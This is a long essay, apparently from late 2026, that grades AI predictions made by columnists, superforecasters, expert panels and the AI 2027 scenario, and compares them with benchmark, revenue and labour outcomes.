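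By late November Roose was a contributing writer at The Atlantic and hosted Machine Gods, a twice-weekly podcast about AI that he and Newton make with NPR. His website still featured a piece on why "we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously", apparently his March 2025 column.

Roose had accepted that readers might discount what AI executives say about AGI. Readers can now discount his views too, though to a lesser degree, since he has a podcast and a bestselling book about AI to sell. But his business does not depend on AGI arriving on time, because a crash in the AI industry would also give him material.

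### The book and the 10%

While still at the Times, Roose wrote on his newsletter's *About* page that the race to superhuman AI was "one of the most consequential technological projects in history". He worried that nobody was keeping a record of it, because people in the industry talked at house parties and in disappearing messages. His book, *The AGI Chronicles*, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By default he promised not to attribute what interviewees told him, which probably got him franker answers but makes the book harder for others to check.

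Roose told CBS News that he had wanted to write a neutral account. When the interviewer asked whether he agreed with Amodei that responsible people have to build dangerous AI before others do, he said it was not his place to accept or reject the argument, but he was convinced Amodei meant it. He traced the idea to Leo Szilard, a physicist who first tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret and then urged the US government to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis could.

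Roose's reporting is therefore a partial answer to Marcus's complaint that AI companies talk about AGI to justify their valuations. If Amodei believes what he says, he is not merely marketing, though he could still be wrong.

In the same interview, Roose said he tried not to give a figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction, but "when pressed" put it at about 10%, roughly the median among the AI researchers he knows. He added that this made him an optimist in San Francisco.

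Nobody can score this estimate, because Roose gave no period for it and a 10% risk means humanity would probably survive anyway. His comparison with researchers is also unreliable. The ones he knows are not a random sample, and he said he had often found that people privately put the risk much higher than they would admit in public. If many of the researchers he knows do this, the median of their real estimates could be well above 10%.

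He also said he had become more optimistic because politicians and the public were now discussing the danger. He had worried more when only "a bunch of weirdos in the Bay Area" took AI safety seriously. He repeated what he had written in 2025, that the definition of AGI did not matter much, although he had since changed his own. He was still promoting the book a month later, on 8 November, in Here & Now's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence*.

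### A retraction after eleven years

Matthews now works for the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In his essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, online by late May 2026, he recalled attending a 2015 conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He admired their work on global health but was surprised that so many of them were talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting them from the world's poorest people.

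"It is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong," he wrote in 2026. He had thought the people he met at the conference were making a bad bet with their careers. They included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who is responsible for the personality of its Claude models.

He retracted one specific mistake, which was dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He could not simply adopt the view of the people he met, because they disagreed with one another about AI then and still do.

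Matthews also explained how he had gone wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people seemed frivolous to him.

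Matthews now gives much more weight to the community he once criticised, partly because some of its members have made accurate short-term forecasts. He risks overcorrecting, because anyone looking back from 2026 will remember the people whose strange predictions came true and forget the many whose predictions did not. Matthews knows this, and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where such speculation went badly wrong. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, though in 2015 he would not have listened to them at all.

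His employer's interest in AI risk also gives him a professional reason to hold his new view, but he mentions the job himself. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj raised a different objection, that the people who foresaw powerful AI may have made matters worse by doing so.

### Two writers who shifted

Soon after ChatGPT's release, the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that language models would not destroy the human race. In a later post, *My thoughts on AI safety*, he said he was "not very afraid" that a superintelligent AI would either. But in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) concluded that humanity's future was now mostly outside its control.

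When readers asked Smith what had changed his mind, he replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the simple answer was "I was in a worse mood", because his rabbit was ill. The post's subtitle, "Things have gotten scarier since 2023", gives another reason.

Smith's old and new claims can both be true, because people could lose power to AI without dying out, just as a pet rabbit has no control over its future but may be very well looked after. He had therefore narrowed his earlier reassurance considerably but not quite withdrawn it.

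Derek Thompson, who hosts the podcast Plain English, appears to have changed his view of AI companies' finances. In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) described the view that AI does significant work but is still a bubble, because the companies cannot earn back their spending in time. He wrote that this "was basically my position for much of last year". The past tense implies that he no longer held that view, but he was listing the views people hold and did not present the remark as a retraction.

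Thompson thought people talked past one another because they treated separate questions, such as whether AI is useful and whether it can think, as one. Some East Coast journalists considered him an AI booster, while AI investors in San Francisco had shouted at him, somewhat playfully, for suggesting there was a bubble.

His view on jobs was close to Klein's. He wrote in February that it was hard to see any effect of AI on the labour market, and he thought history was the best reason to expect the effect to come slowly. The telephone was patented in 1876 but did not reach half of American households until the 1940s. As evidence for a faster effect, he cited Pew surveys in which 50% to 70% of Americans said they used AI every week.

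His guest, the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, described how jobs could disappear before AI was good enough to do them. Chief executives had told him they liked their staff and would prefer to wait, but investors wanted returns on the companies' AI spending now. The quickest way to show a return is to cut jobs. Klein's arguments about demand do not rule this out, because they concern how many workers companies will eventually need, and a company can fire people in the meantime and regret it later.

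### What the sceptics said next

Marcus did not change his mind. In November 2025, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he recalled telling the Times in December 2022 that ChatGPT made for "nifty" demonstrations but was unreliable and did not understand the physical world. He thought this assessment had held up.

By early March 2026 Marcus had gone further. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* includes part of an essay he drafted in summer 2025, in which he wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". He argued that language models could not reliably tell the time, count letters or follow the rules of chess, and that it was absurd to expect developers to solve all such problems in 24 to 36 months. Thirty-six months from summer 2025 is mid-2028, a few months after the end of the period he had given Klein.

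Parts of Marcus's draft were already out of date when he published it. He had been "hard-pressed" to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention, and he described their success in programming as "autocomplete", but coding agents were already building whole websites by then. He also set a higher standard that may hold up better, writing that talk of AGI's dangers becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and engineers. The mathematical results AI companies announced that autumn will be good evidence on this once other mathematicians have checked them.

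People who warned that AGI was imminent had hoped to slow AI down, but Marcus now complained that they had given the companies free publicity and persuaded officials that language models were vital to the nation. He thought this might help explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive when Anthropic resisted letting the government use its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that no human supervises.

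Roose drew the opposite conclusion from the same publicity. He thought public alarm had made governments more likely to get AI under control. Neither man can show what would have happened if the warnings had been quieter. AI companies also had plenty of publicity of their own, and a defence secretary might want a powerful new tool whatever columnists wrote. Their views on preparation are closer than they sound. Marcus wrote that even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away, "it's not a lot", and Roose had said in 2025 that we should prepare even if his date was wrong by a decade.

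Newport's position moved a little during 2025. In August he wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that new models no longer brought the large leaps in practical ability that people had once expected. By December he was limiting his criticism to work other than programming. Most of the evidence against him dates from 2026, so his December article cannot show whether that evidence changed his mind.

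### Who went back and checked?

The table sorts these responses into four kinds. In a retraction, the writer says the earlier claim was wrong. In a narrowing, the writer keeps the claim but limits it. In a redefinition, the writer changes the meaning of the claim's main term, and in a reaffirmation, the writer repeats the claim.

| Writer | Earlier claim | Later statement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
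| Matthews | Concern about AI is a distraction (2015) | By May 2026 | Retraction |
| Klein | Automated coding will affect jobs (March 2025) | May 2026 | Narrowing |
| Smith | Language models will not destroy humanity (2023) | February 2026 | Narrowing |
| Thompson | AI is useful but a bubble (2025) | February 2026 | Narrowing, by implication |
| Newport | New models bring no large practical leaps (August 2025) | December 2025 | Narrowing |
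| Roose | AGI arrives in about 2026 (March 2025) | October 2026 | Redefinition |
| Roose | Powerful AI deserves serious preparation (March 2025) | June to November 2026 | Reaffirmation |
| Marcus | AGI will not arrive within two to three years (March 2025) | March 2026 | Reaffirmation |

Matthews, Smith and Marcus each revisited specific earlier claims, but only Matthews said plainly that he had been wrong. Marcus chose an old interview and an old draft that he thought had been right, though nobody could have held him to the draft because he had never published it. Klein did not mention his 2025 forecasts in his essay on jobs, and Roose did not mention his when he told CBS News that AI had met his definition of AGI. David Brooks admitted doubts about his scepticism in 2023 but had put them aside by 2024.

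Other people checked some of the predictions. Piper reviewed a year of other writers' predictions in December 2025 and concluded that AI was not "even slowing down". The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the forecasts of Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest critics, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu was not looking only for sceptics' mistakes, since he had also reviewed well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

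Zitron thinks sceptics face a double standard. In *How to argue with an AI booster*, a Where's Your Ed At piece circulating by late August 2025, he complained that critics of AI must constantly prove themselves, while the Times could run a feature on the AI 2027 scenario, which he called "fan fiction", without anyone objecting. He is right that an optimist with a distant or missing deadline can go unchallenged for years. But his own forecast of a $50 billion market was easy to check because he gave a number, which few of the columnists on either side did.

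## How did other forecasters do?

Many other people made dated forecasts about AI in these years, and their results give some idea of how hard forecasting was. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated recent AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

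### Todd's scores

According to Todd, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and he thought only slightly.

In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) so he could score himself as well. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Two measures in the table are benchmarks. FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard programming problems.

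| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | A range that included the result | 5.7% |
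| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for the leading companies | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd underestimated progress on both benchmarks, and thought his revenue forecast might prove too optimistic. He said that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, an equally large improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

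Todd has a stake in the finding that the companies were nearly right, because many readers accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also publishes his own misses, including some large ones. For example, he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved maths problem by the end of 2027, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

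The outcomes Todd looks at are also mostly benchmarks and revenue, on which AI did very well. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none. So "almost everyone underestimated it" applies to AI's capabilities and revenue, not to its effects on the wider economy.

Even on benchmarks, the result depends on who was forecasting and when. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI on the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered predictions for the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to about 24% a week after her forecast. Her big mistake was underestimating revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year, but they reached $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey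 had given her too low a starting figure.

### The forecasting panel

In late 2025 LEAP asked its members about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

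The miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd's 53% figure for the end of the year would be eight problems.

The panel also underestimated growth in METR's 80% time horizon. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

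An earlier tournament had produced similar errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a range of risks and technologies. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. But the same forecasters greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper and how fast carbon capture would grow. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

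Maths produced the widest misses. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that by about 2054 AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. LEAP's experts were much closer: *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's 2026 proof for Navier–Stokes, one of the seven, the researchers' median will have been about 28 years too late, but LEAP's forecast would still look reasonable.

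### How fast is "65% of the pace"?

AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed with Ross Douthat, is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In February 2026, two of its writers estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that company valuations would reach $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI took six months, until October, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was well behind. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85%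 by the middle of 2025, and it rose to 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such results into one figure, 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event set in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would happen after about 31 months, in November 2027. They later revised the figure to about 75%, which would move the event to about July 2027.

The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February result rose from about 65% to 75%, though they thought this was a worse guide. An August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a range of 70–90%. It also noted that China had not, as far as anyone could tell, merged its AI projects into one national effort, and that a survey showed no rise in the share of people who considered AI a top issue.

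Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check. A bigger limitation is that the most important part of the scenario was still in the future. In AI 2027, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and improves itself until it is superintelligent. Events were roughly on schedule in 2025 and 2026, which is some evidence that the writers understand the technology, but it can't show whether AI will speed up its own development as they describe.

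Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore did overestimate the pace of progress, but by less than most of the LEAP panel underestimated it.

### Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus publishes predictions every year and then scores them. He counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He was right that AGI would not arrive that year, contrary to Elon Musk's forecast. But predicting that something extraordinary won't happen within 12 months is usually safe, and some of his other conclusions, such as that AI agents were not reliable, depend on the standard used.

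An independent review, *2025 in AI predictions*, supports Marcus on at least one prediction, that by the end of 2025 no system would complete more than four of the tasks he set with Miles Brundage. The review judged that AI could perhaps manage the reading comprehension task, but not four of the tasks. It also marked down some enthusiasts, including Aidan McLau, who had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025.

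Marcus's list for 2026 is more varied.

| Marcus's prediction | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGI does not arrive in 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Humanoid robots for the home are "all demo and very little product" | Not yet due |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI increases | Not checkable |
| People come to see 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | Not checkable |
| AI becomes an issue in the midterm elections | Borne out |
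| Trump may eventually distance himself from AI | Not checkable |

His midterm prediction was good, because AI turned out to matter to many voters. His bubble prediction is much weaker, because he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell. AI companies' revenue more than tripled in the months after he made it. That isn't what one would expect at "the beginning of the end", but investors can lose confidence in a growing company too.

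Marcus also predicted that he would do worse in 2026 than in 2025, because he thought the field was becoming more open to new ideas. He may already have done worse on maths. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt forecast the kind of progress that AI companies announced in autumn 2026, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Most of the announced results still need checking. But if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, even McLau's overconfident forecast will have been only about nine months early.

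### When do forecasters expect AGI now?

Forecasters' dates are still more than 20 years apart. Anthropic gave one of the earliest in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. A writer at Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official date (*What's up with Anthropic predicting*). Sam Altman said in 2025 that AGI would "probably" come before the end of Trump's term (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). Kokotajlo's forecast for automated programming comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

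| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI | Probably by January 2029 |
| Metaculus forecasters, around the start of 2026 | AGI | November 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 (median) |
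| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (median) |

Much of the spread comes from forecasters defining AGI differently. LEAP defines it as a system on sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. A system could meet Roose's 2025 definition and still be too expensive to meet LEAP's. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

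Kokotajlo's milestone is narrower, since it covers only programming. In August he and his colleagues also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow AI down, as with the pauses of 2026, a late arrival would not show that he had misjudged the technology.

LEAP's panel expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, so it seems right to move its dates somewhat earlier, but nobody knows by how much. The panel's standard is whether AI can do whole jobs, and progress on that has been harder to see than progress on tests.

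### What did the columnists add?

The columnists added little caution to their sources' dates for AGI itself. Klein adopted his insiders' estimate of two to three years, and Friedman's date fell in the middle of Craig Mundie's range. Roose's dates were close to Anthropic's and earlier than those of Demis Hassabis, whom he also quoted.

The columnists made the predictions they reported easier to fulfil. Klein's AGI had to be better than most people at computer work, whereas Anthropic's had to match Nobel Prize winners. Roose's main forecast required only that a company announce it had built AGI. Only Douthat openly doubted the forecast he was reporting.

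At the time, some readers thought journalists and forecasters should pay less attention to company leaders. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* called the leaders' statements a weak data point and recommended surveys instead, including one in which superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2081. The commenter also pointed out that Dario Amodei had said in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still saying two to three years about 20 months later.

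That is a good reason to distrust Amodei's dates, but a columnist who had followed the advice would have done worse on capabilities, because superforecasters expected much less progress in AI than there was. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as promised. If Klein's insiders were off by a factor of three, their three years would become nine, and AGI would arrive in 2034.

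In March 2025, Amodei made his best-known coding forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. With Todd's correction, the forecast holds for Anthropic if the head of Claude Code is right about the company's code, but not for the software industry as a whole. *2025 in AI predictions* says Amodei was "probably wrong", but that it would not be surprising if the true figure was fairly high.

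The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher on company leaders. In September it counted only one of five settled forecasts as correct. The four misses included Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably less accurate than average. Altman's forecast also deserves partial credit.

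The columnists were right not to follow company leaders too closely on social effects. Roose's doubts about Amodei's timeline for jobs and Klein's decision not to give a timeline both look sensible so far, although this caution also made their own predictions vaguer.

Knowing the technology well does not seem to be enough to predict what society will do with it. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting how AI would develop through 2026. He foresaw chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, models that worked through long notes before answering, and AI assistants that could use a computer. But he also expected a flood of AI propaganda and rival political groups retreating to separate internets, and he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he had basically got this wrong. He correctly predicted that AI would not yet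 be boosting GDP in 2026, so people can expect rapid technical progress without expecting immediate economic upheaval.

The LEAP panel's forecasts about work are less dramatic than Amodei's and much easier to check than Roose's "tip of the iceberg". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert predicted in late 2025 that people with no more than a year's experience would make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023. If the experts are right, the shortage of entry-level jobs that Roose described will last for years without becoming much worse, at least at those companies.
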